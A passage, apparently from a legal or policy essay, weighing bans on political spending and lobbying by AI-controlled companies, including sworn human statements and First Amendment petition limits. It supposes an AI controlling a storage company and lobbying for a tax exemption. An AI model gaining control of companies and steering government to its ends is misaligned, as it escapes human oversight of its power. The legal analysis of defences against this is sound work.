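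A narrow ban would be more useful if the law also required a sworn statement from a human decision-maker. The ban would make the spending itself illegal, so a prosecutor could also pursue a lobbyist or consultant who knowingly helped. Some decision-makers would lie in the statement anyway. Others would probably resign rather than sign it, and the company would have to find someone less cautious.

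None of these bans would stop the storage company from hiring a lobbyist to ask for its tax exemption. Foreign companies may lobby Congress as long as their lobbyists register, and Montana's and Hawaii's laws concern elections. A ban on lobbying by AI-controlled companies would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment right to petition the government. The Constitution gives that right to "the people", which might help the government defend the ban, but courts have long let companies exercise it. Officials could more easily refuse to meet such a company, since the right to petition doesn't oblige them to listen, but they would first have to know that an AI controlled it.
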